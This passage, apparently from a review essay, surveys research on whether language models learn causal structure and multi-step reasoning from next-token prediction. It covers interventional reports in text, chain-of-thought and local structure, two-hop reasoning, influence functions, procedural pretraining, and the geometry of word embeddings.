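The main reply to the objection is that text reports interventions as well as observations. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that experimental results are still interventional data for someone who only reads about them. Fiction describes interventions too. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) gives the example of Alice in Wonderland, who drinks from a bottle and shrinks, then eats a cake and grows.

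One such report could settle the question about the diary. Suppose the person adds, "In June my doctor made me walk every day, and I was in a good mood on 24 of the 30 days." We would expect 24 good days if walking affects mood, and 15 if mood affects walking. The reported result is about 320 times as probable if walking affects mood, assuming that the doctor's attention did not cheer the person up.

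Reports of this kind can also contain causal structure that lets a model lower its loss by distinguishing intervention from observation. Suppose that mood affects walking, and that the text contains many entries about days when the doctor insisted on a walk. When predicting mood in those entries, a model that carries over the 0.8 from ordinary days has an average loss of 0.92, while a model that predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

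Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested whether next-token training can turn such reports into usable causal knowledge. They invented a small language that describes 59,049 causal models, each with four variables and its own four-letter name. Some texts in the language report measurements, often after an intervention on one or two variables. Others contain a counterfactual question and its correct answer. They trained a transformer on both kinds of text, but for 1,000 of the causal models the training data included only measurement texts.

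The transformer nevertheless answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 models with an average error of 0.016, on variables that ranged from −10 to 10. Always giving the average answer would have produced an error of 2.24. The transformer could not have recalled the answers, because its training text did not contain them.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the causal models inside the network. Each arrow had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, and probes could read these weights from the network's activity with 65–77% accuracy at the best layer for each weight, compared with 33% for guessing. In one example, they altered the activity until a probe read a weight as 1 instead of 0, and the network's answers changed to those that the altered causal model implies. This is evidence that the network used its representation of the causal model to produce its answers.

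The invented language makes the task much easier than ordinary text would. A special token marks every intervention, no report is false, and the training text includes worked counterfactual answers for about 58,000 other causal models. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) stress that real data on interventions are limited and costly, and that nobody can observe the outcome of a counterfactual. They had language models write simulated causal systems as computer programs, which can supply any number of correct answers. Training a model on these systems improved its causal reasoning on medical material it had not trained on, so ordinary training had evidently left room for improvement.

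*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) gives a less generous account of what a language model learns from reports, in which the model absorbs the patterns scientists use to state causal claims, and these patterns track real causes because the scientists understood those causes. This account is close to the causal parrots view, but it is hard to apply to the invented language, where the network had to work out each causal model from noisy numbers.

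### Learning to experiment by imitation

A reader does not need to know the effect of every intervention if it has learned how to find out. Lampinen and colleagues argue that somebody could, in principle, become a scientist just by reading a textbook about past experiments, if they can intervene later. Suppose an expert always sets each variable in turn first, then uses the results to reach a goal. The first part is a fixed routine, so it is easy to imitate. Carrying it out on a new system gives the learner the information it needs for the second part.

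The test used a new causal graph over five variables, A to E, in each episode. An expert program set each variable to 4 or −4 and recorded what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best intervention. The learner was an agent with a transformer as its memory. During training it only learned to predict the expert's actions, much as a language model learns to predict tokens, and never acted itself.

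In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the agent choose its own actions in graphs where E depended most strongly on D. To raise E, the agent had to discover this link, which no training episode had contained. It earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value of E, or acting on the variable with the strongest statistical relation to E.

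In another version, only five of ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue indicated which ones. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when it had never seen the expert test that combination.

When the researchers replaced the experiments with a period of observation, in both training and testing, the agent did much worse. It had learned from passive data how to experiment and use the results, but it still needed the experiments, so the identifiability objection still holds for each new graph. The agent also needed variety in training. It generalised less well with 428 different graph structures than with the 1,277 in the main experiment, and it did poorly with 195.

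In a harder task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the agent earned a reward for picking the one that was unique in whichever feature counted in that episode. It could first transform objects and see which choices earned a reward. Agents learned the task much more effectively if they also had to predict a sentence explaining each outcome, for example that the relevant feature was shape.

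Explanations also resolved an ambiguity in the rewards. In one experiment, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. The researchers then tested the agents with objects that were each unique in only one of these features. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape tended to choose the uniquely shaped object, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture tended to choose the uniquely textured one. Ordinary text contains many such explanations, which may be one reason a language model can learn more about causes than it could from a record of events alone.

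Lampinen and colleagues also tried a text version of the task on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. The prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three features ever counted. Chinchilla could solve games in which the third feature counted, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. Without them, it had some success only with the two familiar features.

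This is good evidence that next-token training can produce a model that can extend a strategy for experimenting to a new case, but weaker evidence that the model would experiment sensibly on its own. The examples showed the whole strategy, always testing colour, shape and texture in the same order. For each condition, the researchers also tried ten prompts and kept the one that worked best on the two familiar features.

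Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that their graphs were small and had no feedback loops, and that the agents could choose from only a few possible actions. They do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models with some interactive training to develop more robust causal strategies.

### Comparing contexts that differ in one word

Even if text contains the necessary information, a predictor needs some way to extract it. Pietsch argues that language models do this by *difference-making*, which comes from the *method of difference* made famous by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. For example, a person can find out which switch controls a ceiling light by flipping one switch and leaving the others alone. The switch is relevant if the light changes and irrelevant if it doesn't, at least with the other switches set as they are.

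The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A training text pairs circumstances (the tokens so far) with an outcome (the next token).
2. A large and varied corpus contains many contexts that differ in some tokens but agree in others.
3. A model that treats a relevant token as irrelevant, or the reverse, will mispredict some of these cases and have a higher loss.
4. Gradient descent lowers the loss, so it gradually sorts relevant tokens from irrelevant ones.
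5. If the corpus is well chosen, the resulting structure corresponds to relations in the world.

Pietsch's example starts with a sentence stating that the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund". If we replace "word" with "token", the last word is still "Hund". If we replace "German" with "French", it becomes "chien", and if we replace "dog" with "cat", it becomes "Katze". A model that ignored the name of the language would have to predict the same thing for all three "dog" sentences. It would do best by giving "Hund" a probability of two thirds and "chien" one third, for an average loss of 0.64. Using the name could reduce the loss to zero.

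This is a plausible account of how training picks out the words that matter. Pietsch does not claim that models apply the method of difference explicitly, and acknowledges that gradient descent may stop at a poor solution or that the text may vary too little. If the corpus contained only the sentence with "dog", "word" and "German" and another with "cat", "token" and "French", a model could not learn which of the three changes altered the translation.

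But a *difference-maker for the next word* need not be a cause in the world. The word "German", for example, does not cause anything to be a dog. Pietsch accepts this and says that the method finds necessary connections, which may be causal, definitional or grammatical. Finding a difference-maker is therefore not enough for a model to identify which kind of connection it is.

Relations that are not necessary at all pose a more serious problem. One text might contain "The barometer fell, and by evening there was a storm", and another "The barometer rose, and by evening there was sunshine". Changing "fell" to "rose" greatly changes the prediction of what follows, but moving the barometer's needle would not change the weather.

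Suppose that rain always makes the street wet, and that on 95% of days people wear raincoats if and only if it rains. Pietsch's reply to such cases is that a model that can predict the wet street from the rain should learn to ignore the raincoats, because relying on them would only add errors. This works if the text mentions the rain. If the text mentions only the raincoats, training will favour using them. If it rains on half the days, a model that uses the raincoats has an average loss of 0.20, against 0.69 for one that ignores them.

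To exclude such mistakes, the method of difference requires *homogeneity*, Pietsch's term for the condition that nothing else that might be relevant varies between the cases. For language models, Pietsch takes this to mean that the preceding tokens must determine the next token, or at least give it a fairly stable probability. That is a reasonable condition for prediction but too weak for finding causes. A falling barometer gives a storm a stable probability even though air pressure, which neither sentence mentions, also differs between the situations they describe.

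Pietsch's own mathematics points the same way. If a token follows in a proportion $y$ of cases and the model gives it probability $x$, the average loss is

$$-y\ln x-(1-y)\ln(1-x),$$

which is lowest when $x=y$. So training pushes the model towards the frequencies in its text. In the diary, this gives 0.8 for a good mood after a walk, whichever way the arrow points. An experimenter who flips a switch knows why the switch moved, whereas in a corpus, whatever made two contexts differ may also have affected what came next.

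Difference-making can still lead to causal knowledge when the text describes interventions. If some sentences say that a barometer's needle fell and others say that a child pushed it down, the words "pushed it down" make a difference to whether "storm" follows. A model that learns this has learned something about what an intervention would do. The difference-making account therefore works best when combined with the reply about reported experiments, and how much causal knowledge a model can gain this way depends on how often writers describe such cases.

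### Causal structure in models of board games

In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) looked for causal structure inside transformers that predict moves in Othello and chess. One model was trained on about 132,000 real Othello games and the other on about 2.9 million chess games. Neither was given the rules or a picture of the board. In Othello, a move flips some of the opponent's discs, which can make later moves possible. A causal graph of a game therefore has arrows from a move to the later moves that depend on it.

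The researchers read the graphs from the last attention layer, where each attention head assigns a number to how much every position draws on each earlier one. They treat this number as the total influence of one move on another, through all the paths between them. If $G$ holds the strengths of the direct arrows among $n$ moves, the total influences are

$$(I-G)^{-1}=I+G+G^2+\dots+G^{n-1}.$$

For example, if move 1 influences move 2 with strength 0.5 and move 2 influences move 3 with strength 0.4, then move 1 influences move 3 with strength 0.2 through move 2, even with no direct arrow between them. The method uses these total influences to calculate how strongly the moves should be correlated. It then tests whether each correlation disappears when it holds other moves fixed. The correlation between moves 1 and 3 disappears when move 2 is held fixed, so the method removes any direct arrow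 between them.

The tests also give a confidence score. Their *p-values* (the probabilities of a correlation at least as strong arising by chance) should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 for unrelated moves and cluster near 0 for related ones. The score is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the p-values for unrelated moves minus the entropy of those for related moves, so a high score means that the attention clearly separates the two groups.

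Rohekar and colleagues then gave the models games made of random legal moves, which are very different from games people play to win. In Othello, the model's next move was legal 95% of the time on average, but only 88% after 15 moves. In both games, legal moves were more common when the confidence score was higher. Switching off the heads with the lowest scores did less damage than switching off those with the highest, which suggests that the models use the heads with clearer structure.

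At every game length compared, the average score was higher before legal moves than before illegal ones, but the difference was statistically significant only for games of 15 to 22 moves. With raw attention values alone, the difference was significant at only one length, so the tests that build the graph seem to add information beyond those values.

However, an unfamiliar position might both blur the attention and lead to a bad move, without the blurring causing the error. Rohekar and colleagues use individual games to illustrate the match between graphs and rules, while their main tests concern confidence and legality. They also acknowledge that attention captures only associations and that a causal reading needs further assumptions.

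In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) re-examine their earlier finding that the weights of a network trained to predict time series seemed to reveal which series influenced which. A plain linear model did as well or better, and about 60% of an apparent benefit from data on interventions came from having more data. They did not study attention or games, but their results show that a causal interpretation of a predictor can easily seem correct until someone runs the right controls.

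Other work supports the narrower claim that predictors learn which tokens depend on which. *Models with a Cause* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2026) found that transformers learned the statistical properties needed to recover such dependencies in artificial sequences. *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph* (Math and Lienhart) uses a pretrained predictor to find causes in sequences of events, such as those from vehicle diagnostics.

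Causes are unusually easy to find in the record of a board game such as Othello. The record contains every move in order, and the starting position never changes. Together with the rules, this determines which moves are legal, so the only important hidden causes are the players' plans. The tokens in an Othello record are the events themselves, whereas the tokens in ordinary text are somebody's description of events. A news story may mention the flood before the rain, leave out the blocked drain, and repeat a false claim about who was to blame. A graph of how the story's words depend on each other could be entirely accurate and still not show what would have happened if the drain had been clear.

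## Why intermediate steps help when facts are scattered across documents

A collection of documents can contain all the facts needed to answer a question even if no single document does. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" A Wikipedia page about France names the capital but usually does not describe its climate, while the page about Paris does. A model trained on both pages has good evidence linking France to Paris and Paris to an oceanic climate, but little linking France's capital directly to a climate. If the model first writes that the capital of France is Paris, the climate is easy to predict from what it learned about Paris.

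Writing out an intermediate step can help a model even though it adds no new data about the world. Prystawski and colleagues attribute the benefit to *local structure*, meaning that variables tend to appear together in the training data only when they are strongly related. Most documents cover a few closely connected topics, much as people mostly see what is near them. A learner can directly estimate how two variables are related if they appear together, but it has to chain several such estimates to relate variables it has never seen together.

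### Chaining probabilities

Let $A$ be 1 if a barometer reads low, $B$ be 1 if the air pressure is low, and $C$ be 1 if a storm follows. Some texts mention barometers and pressure, others mention pressure and storms, and none mention barometers and storms. A learner can still relate the barometer to the storm by adding up the possibilities for the pressure:

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A).$$

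The formula holds only if $A$ gives no further information about $C$ once $B$ is known. That is true here if the barometer is related to storms only through the pressure.

Suppose the barometer reads low on half of all days. The pressure is low on 90% of the days with a low reading and on 20% of the others. A storm follows on 80% of the days with low pressure and on 10% of the others. After a low reading, the chance of a storm is

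$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.1=0.73.$$

The same calculation gives 0.24 after a normal reading, so storms follow on 48.5% of days overall. A predictor trained on data that never pairs barometers with storms might answer with this base rate, 0.485. On days with a low reading, its average loss would be 0.71, compared with 0.58 for a predictor that uses pressure as an intermediate step.

Prystawski and colleagues compare three ways of getting such an estimate from a trained model. In *direct prediction*, the model gives the probability of the target straight after the observed variable. In *scaffolded generation*, the researchers choose the best intermediate variables and the model fills in their values. In *free generation*, the model generates both the variables and their values until it reaches the target.

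Averaging many chains of written values approximates the sum in the formula, but a single chain does not. After a low reading, the model writes "low pressure" 90% of the time and then gives a storm a probability of 0.8. The rest of the time it writes "normal pressure" and gives a storm a probability of 0.1. The average over many attempts approaches 0.73. Across the two readings, one attempt has a mean squared error of 0.061, slightly worse than the 0.060 from always answering with the base rate, but the average of ten attempts has an error of 0.006. Prystawski and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments, where written steps did worse than direct prediction with one or two attempts and better with more than three. They therefore averaged ten attempts.

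### A proof for chains

Prystawski and colleagues call the advantage of intermediate steps over direct prediction the *reasoning gap*. They prove that it exists for a chain of variables $Y_1,\dots,Y_N$, each depending only on the one before, when the training data shows only adjacent pairs. The proof concerns a model $q$ that minimises

$$R(q)=H(p,q)+H(u,q).$$

Here $H(p,q)$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the training data $p$. The other term is the loss on sequences drawn uniformly at random, $u$, which pulls every prediction towards even odds. It also determines what the model predicts for pairs that never occur in training. The argument has four steps:

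1. For adjacent variables, both terms matter, so the best prediction is a weighted average of the true probability and even odds.
2. For variables that never appear together, only the random sequences matter, so direct prediction gives even odds, $1/k$ for variables with $k$ possible values.
3. Chaining the predictions for adjacent variables gives $\lambda p_{\text{true}}+(1-\lambda)/k$, where $\lambda$ is the product of the weights on the truth at each link.
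4. The squared bias of the chained estimate is therefore $(1-\lambda)^2$ times that of direct prediction, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1.

For example, take a chain of three variables with values 0 and 1, where each matches its neighbour 90% of the time. If the first is 1, the third is 1 with probability 0.82. Suppose the model's estimate for each link is a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on the true probability and 10% on even odds. The model then gives neighbours an 86% chance of matching, and chaining two links gives 0.76, whereas direct prediction gives 0.5. Over ten links, the weight $\lambda$ on the true probability would fall to about 0.35, because errors build up along the chain.

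The proof also requires that, for any value of a variable, its probabilities given each possible value of the previous variable sum to 1. The barometer example breaks this condition, since 0.8 and 0.1 sum to 0.9. Prystawski and colleagues point out that they could relax the condition if models fell back on base rates instead of even odds. Their transformers tended towards base rates, but the theory doesn't explain why.

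The theorem follows directly from the assumption that a model has learned nothing about pairs it has not seen. A real transformer might generalise to those pairs without writing any steps, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

### An experiment with missing pairs

Prystawski and colleagues generated random networks of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, joined by 100 arrows. They made most of the dependencies fairly strong, because a variable's base rate is already a nearly correct estimate when other variables hardly affect it. They then picked the ten networks with the strongest relations between certain variables that were not directly connected.

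For each network and each kind of training data, a transformer with about 33 million parameters was trained from scratch on a million samples. Each sample listed some variables and their values in random order, in lines such as "X42=1". In each network, 25 strongly related pairs of variables never appeared together in a sample. The transformer was tested on estimating the probability of one variable in such a pair given the other.

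The training data differed in which variables appeared together:

- With *right neighbourhoods*, a sample contained a randomly chosen variable and others within a few arrows of it, except for about a fifth that the researchers dropped at random.
- With *wrong neighbourhoods*, the groupings came from a different network, so variables that appeared together often had little to do with each other.
- With *full observation*, a sample contained nearly all the variables, but never both members of a missing pair.

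Free and scaffolded generation were clearly more accurate than direct prediction when the neighbourhoods were right. Making the model write the same number of irrelevant variables gave no such benefit, so the content of the steps mattered. Free generation had no substantial advantage when all the variables were observed. When the neighbourhoods were wrong, the models' estimates stayed close to the base rates because the training data contained few reliable links for them to chain.

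The models also learned to choose useful steps. With the right neighbourhoods, 70% of the freely generated traces *separated* the two variables, compared with 34% with the wrong neighbourhoods. Separation means that the written variables captured all the influence between the two. It was not essential, since free generation was about as accurate as scaffolded generation even though 30% of its traces did not fully separate the variables. With full observation, 69% of traces separated the variables, but Prystawski and colleagues think this was because the traces were so long.

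Local data also made training more efficient. Free generation matched the true probabilities closely after about 120 million tokens. In a separate comparison, a model trained on complete samples, with no missing pairs, could learn the tested relations directly. Its direct predictions needed about 650 million tokens to reach the accuracy that free generation with local data reached after about 200 million. These figures count only training tokens, however. Free generation requires more computation for each answer because the model generates intermediate variables ten times.

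Direct prediction was almost perfect for strongly related pairs that appeared together in local training data. This fits the evidence on causal claims, where a model can often recall a relation stated in its corpus. Intermediate steps are useful for relations that are missing from the data but can be linked through other relations in it.

The experiment did not test whether the models knew which variables caused which. The samples contained only observations, in random order, and the test questions asked for each variable in a pair given the other, regardless of the direction of causation. The models could answer them using statistical dependence alone.

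In the barometer example, stepping through the pressure correctly gives a 0.73 chance of a storm after an ordinary low reading. But if somebody pushes the needle down on a randomly chosen day, the chance stays at the base rate of 0.485. Chaining explains how a model can connect scattered facts, but it gives causal answers only if the model's links already contain causal information.

### Separate facts in language models

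Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran the closest test with ordinary English in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They fine-tuned four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also included questions that combined both facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, answered both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on combined questions about the other 243 pairs.

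The models learned the individual facts and did well on the new questions when they wrote the intermediate step. Without it, they did no better than chance. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the same training document, Llama 3 8B sometimes answered correctly without a written step. This fits the explanation from local structure, but the model may have used a shortcut, since "Russ" and "Showing" appeared together in that document.

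Models can sometimes combine separate facts without writing out intermediate steps. In another experiment, Llama 3 8B learned an invented fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and had to combine it with a real one, such as who created the language. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly without written steps. No document could have linked the fictional person to the language's creator. Balesni and colleagues do not know why this worked when combining two invented facts failed.

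The order in which the model stored the facts does not seem to explain the failure. A transformer's layers run in sequence, so it cannot use a fact stored in an early layer after finding the intermediate entity in a later one. But if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be around 50%. Training the first fact of each pair into the lower layers and the second into the layers above them also did not help.

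*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* suggests a different cause. Its experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts. The models could combine two facts if the second had served as the second step of some other training question, but not if they had seen it only on its own. In the failed cases, the lower layers still identified the intermediate entity, but the upper layers had never learned to apply the second fact to it, because when the model learned that fact on its own, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to pass it to the output.

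A written step avoids this problem because the intermediate entity re-enters the network at the first layer as an ordinary token. Running the signal through the same layers twice had a similar effect and let the small transformers combine facts of every kind tested.

Questions that depend on long chains of facts may require written steps even when the facts are not scattered across documents. Detkov and colleagues put every fact in the prompt and had an open model called Kimi answer without written reasoning. Its score fell from 99% on three-fact questions to 29% on six-fact questions.

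### Questions with nothing to chain

Written steps help even with questions that need only one fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with written reasoning switched on and off. On two sets of mostly single-fact questions, the models found more correct answers with reasoning on, and there was no evidence that the more complex questions benefited more.

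Part of the benefit came from the extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. Very long fillers made results worse.

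The content of the reasoning also helped. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly without reasoning but correctly after listing the earlier kings. To test this more generally, the researchers extracted related facts from the model's reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest in the prompt. Even with reasoning off, these facts recovered much of the benefit, and they helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

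*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish this kind of help from chaining. Steps that aid recall should help only when the model has stored the answer, whereas steps that derive the answer from other facts should help even when it has not. For example, a model might infer that Oasis played at the Boardwalk from the facts that the band formed in Manchester and that the club hosted early gigs by new bands there. The paper concludes that reasoning mainly helps models recall what they have stored. An improvement from written steps is therefore weak evidence of chaining unless the question requires it.

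Wrong answers were more common when an intermediate step was wrong. On one set of questions, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of traces with only correct facts, but in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. A smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question. The gap is consistent with chaining, but false facts and wrong answers could also have a common cause, such as patchy knowledge of the subject.

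### Documents that influence a reasoned answer

The local-structure explanation covers facts that a model can chain, but training text also contains demonstrations of how to solve problems. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) examined whether models rely on such demonstrations or on documents that contain the answer.

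The most direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how the answer changes. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining, using

$$I(x)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(x)$ describes how the loss on document $x$ changes with each model parameter. Multiplying it by $-H^{-1}$, which accounts for the curvature of the training loss, estimates how the parameters would change if the document had more weight. The gradient $\nabla f$ then converts this into a change in the answer's log-probability.

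Suppose a model has only two parameters, and giving a document more weight would increase them by 0.2 and 0.1. If the answer's log-probability rises by 3 for each unit of the first parameter and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, the document's score is $3\times0.2-1\times0.1=0.5$. Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the negative log-probability of the model's whole response to compare responses of different lengths.

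The study used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations. The models wrote out their steps, and the scores covered those steps as well as the final answers.

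The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%, even when the researchers counted answers to the separate steps spread over several documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that contained the answer to a step but did not rank in the top 500, so missing documents don't fully explain the low figures.

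Documents that influenced one reasoning question tended to influence others of the same type. For example, a document that helped with one slope question usually helped with slope questions about different points. Most factual questions showed no such overlap, and neither, for the most part, did control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. However, some of the overlap seemed to come from the formatting of the steps.

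The influential documents for slope questions often showed how to calculate a slope. A formula or piece of code for doing so appeared in the top 100 documents for all 20 questions with the larger model and for 16 with the smaller one. These documents did not need to contain the numbers in the question. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned a procedure from many examples and did not just retrieve answers.

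This is good evidence against simple recall on these questions, but it does not show how the models did the calculation. A procedure learned from text could be a structured computation, or a pattern of steps that works only on similar problems. The tasks were also easy ones, chosen because the models got at least 80% of them right.

The 5 million documents were a small sample, which may have missed rare documents that mattered most for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the influential documents they found were so relevant. They also ignored the attention parameters and the later fine-tuning. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that mathematics examples could help with code and code examples with mathematics, especially hard mathematics and easy code. It also left out the attention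 parameters.

It is also uncertain how well influence functions find the documents that matter. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without sentences that supported certain facts or showed certain grammatical patterns. For facts and patterns that only the model trained on those sentences had learned, they checked whether three versions of the method ranked the sentences highly. Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind for one grammatical pattern, but at most 35% were for facts. Many of the other sentences were still relevant, such as ones that mentioned Paris but not France.

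The results of Sindlinger and colleagues weaken the contrast somewhat. If the method often misses sentences that state a fact, it may also have missed answers to reasoning questions that did influence the model. But Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both kinds of question, so a general weakness would not easily explain why answers appeared so much more often for factual ones. They also found that removing influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

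### Training on the output of simple algorithms

If procedures matter separately from facts, data without facts might still be useful. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tested this by training models briefly on the output of simple algorithms before moving on to ordinary data. This output, which they call *procedural data*, includes balanced brackets, sorted lists and lists with the duplicates removed. Ruis and colleagues used "procedural" differently, for documents that were mostly explanations and code written for people.

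In one test, a small transformer had to find the value matching a given key among 30 key-value pairs. Training it beforehand on balanced brackets raised its accuracy from about 10% to 98%. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within the sequences used for this early training, the gains on such tasks disappeared, so they depended on the structure of the data.

The benefit carried over to ordinary text. Models first trained on 2 to 10 million tokens of procedural data reached the usual loss with 55% of the normal amount of natural language, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematical text. Larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, also improved, though they are still small by current standards. A lower loss also does not necessarily mean better reasoning.

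Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* that data generated by different algorithms taught a small transformer different skills. Suitable procedural data prepared it for multiplication better than ordinary web text did. The useful structure was often in the attention layers but sometimes in the MLP layers, and Shinnick and colleagues could combine structures learned from different algorithms. This suggests that training can build reusable ways of processing information before a model has learned any facts to use them on.

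### Steps that follow a familiar pattern

A model can also learn steps that work only in the order used in training. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a transformer on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23, with no written intermediate steps. When the training problems always listed the steps in the order of calculation, the model learned to work through them internally. It was trained on problems with at most five steps but solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems. Patching showed that it passed each intermediate result to the next step.

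When the order of the steps varied, the model instead learned a shortcut, which was to combine the numbers using the signs in front of them and ignore the variables. This works as long as no problem subtracts a variable. Consider $m=16-5$, $z=11-m$ and $b=z+22$. The right answer is 22, since $m$ is 11 and $z$ is 0, but the shortcut gives $16-5+11+22=44$, which is 21 modulo 23. Lin and colleagues found that leading language models of the time had the same weakness when they answered without written steps.

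Writing out the steps does not always prevent such failures. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters and write the result of each. One operation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The models got every problem right when they had practised the combination of operations, but only 0.01% completely right when they had practised each operation but not that combination.

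In one test, the training problems included every combination of operations except moving the first letter to the end twice. The models wrote the first result correctly every time but almost never gave the right final answer. In training, a problem that began with this operation had always continued with the alphabet shift. Zhao and colleagues report that models tended to use the most similar combination from training.

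Another test reversed the order of the operations. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, so a model could follow the old order and still get the right answer. The models did this every time, so their intermediate step was wrong.

The models learned the new combination quickly when trained on a little data containing it, about 0.015% of the training set. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. That seems too strong as a general claim, because their training problems did little to make the models learn each operation separately from what usually came before or after it. In the networks that Prystawski and colleagues used, each variable appeared in many overlapping samples with different neighbours and in different orders, and the models could chain relations across pairs that had never appeared together in training.

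## How word statistics place months on a circle and years on a curve

The other proposed source of apparent reasoning is algebraic structure inside the model. Months form a group, as the hours on a clock do, because counting forward wraps around after twelve. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) recount in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* that several studies have found that language models represent the months on a circle in calendar order. Ordinary text contains very little month arithmetic, so a model is unlikely to have learned the circle from worked sums. It could have learned it simply from how often the names of the months occur near each other.

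### What word embeddings learn

Let $P_i$ be the share of a text's words that are word $i$, and let $P_{ij}$ be the share of nearby word pairs that consist of $i$ and $j$. If words were scattered at random, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The *co-occurrence matrix* has a row and a column for every word, and each entry measures the departure from chance:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

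The entry is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, about 0.67 for words that occur together twice as often as that, and −2 for words that never occur together. Moderate values are close to the logarithm of $P_{ij}/P_iP_j$, which is 0.69 when the ratio is two.

Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns one embedding per word from these pairs alone. It has no attention layers and does not use word order. Training adjusts the embeddings so that two words that often occur together have embeddings with a large *inner product*, the sum of the products of their matching entries.

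In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) worked out what a close approximation of word2vec learns. They replaced its loss with a polynomial and chose convenient weights for the word pairs. Training then brings the table of inner products as close as possible to $M$, and the best solution is built from the leading eigenvectors of $M$. An *eigenvector* is a pattern $v$, with one number for each word, that the matrix only rescales, so that $Mv=\lambda v$, where the factor $\lambda$ is its *eigenvalue*. Each coordinate of the embeddings is one such pattern multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and a model with 200 dimensions uses the 200 patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The model learns these patterns roughly one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue.

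On Wikipedia, the leading patterns corresponded to broad topics such as biography, government and geography. The approximation seems good. On a standard test of analogies, word2vec scored 68.0%, the simplified model scored 65.1%, and embeddings computed directly from the matrix, without training, scored 66.3%.

### Analogies by addition

The best-known example of this kind is that the embedding of "king", minus that of "man", plus that of "woman", is close to that of "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive this from the co-occurrence matrix by assuming that each word has several yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, and that each attribute independently affects which words appear near it. The attributes' effects on the co-occurrence probabilities then multiply, so their effects on the logarithms of those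 probabilities add.

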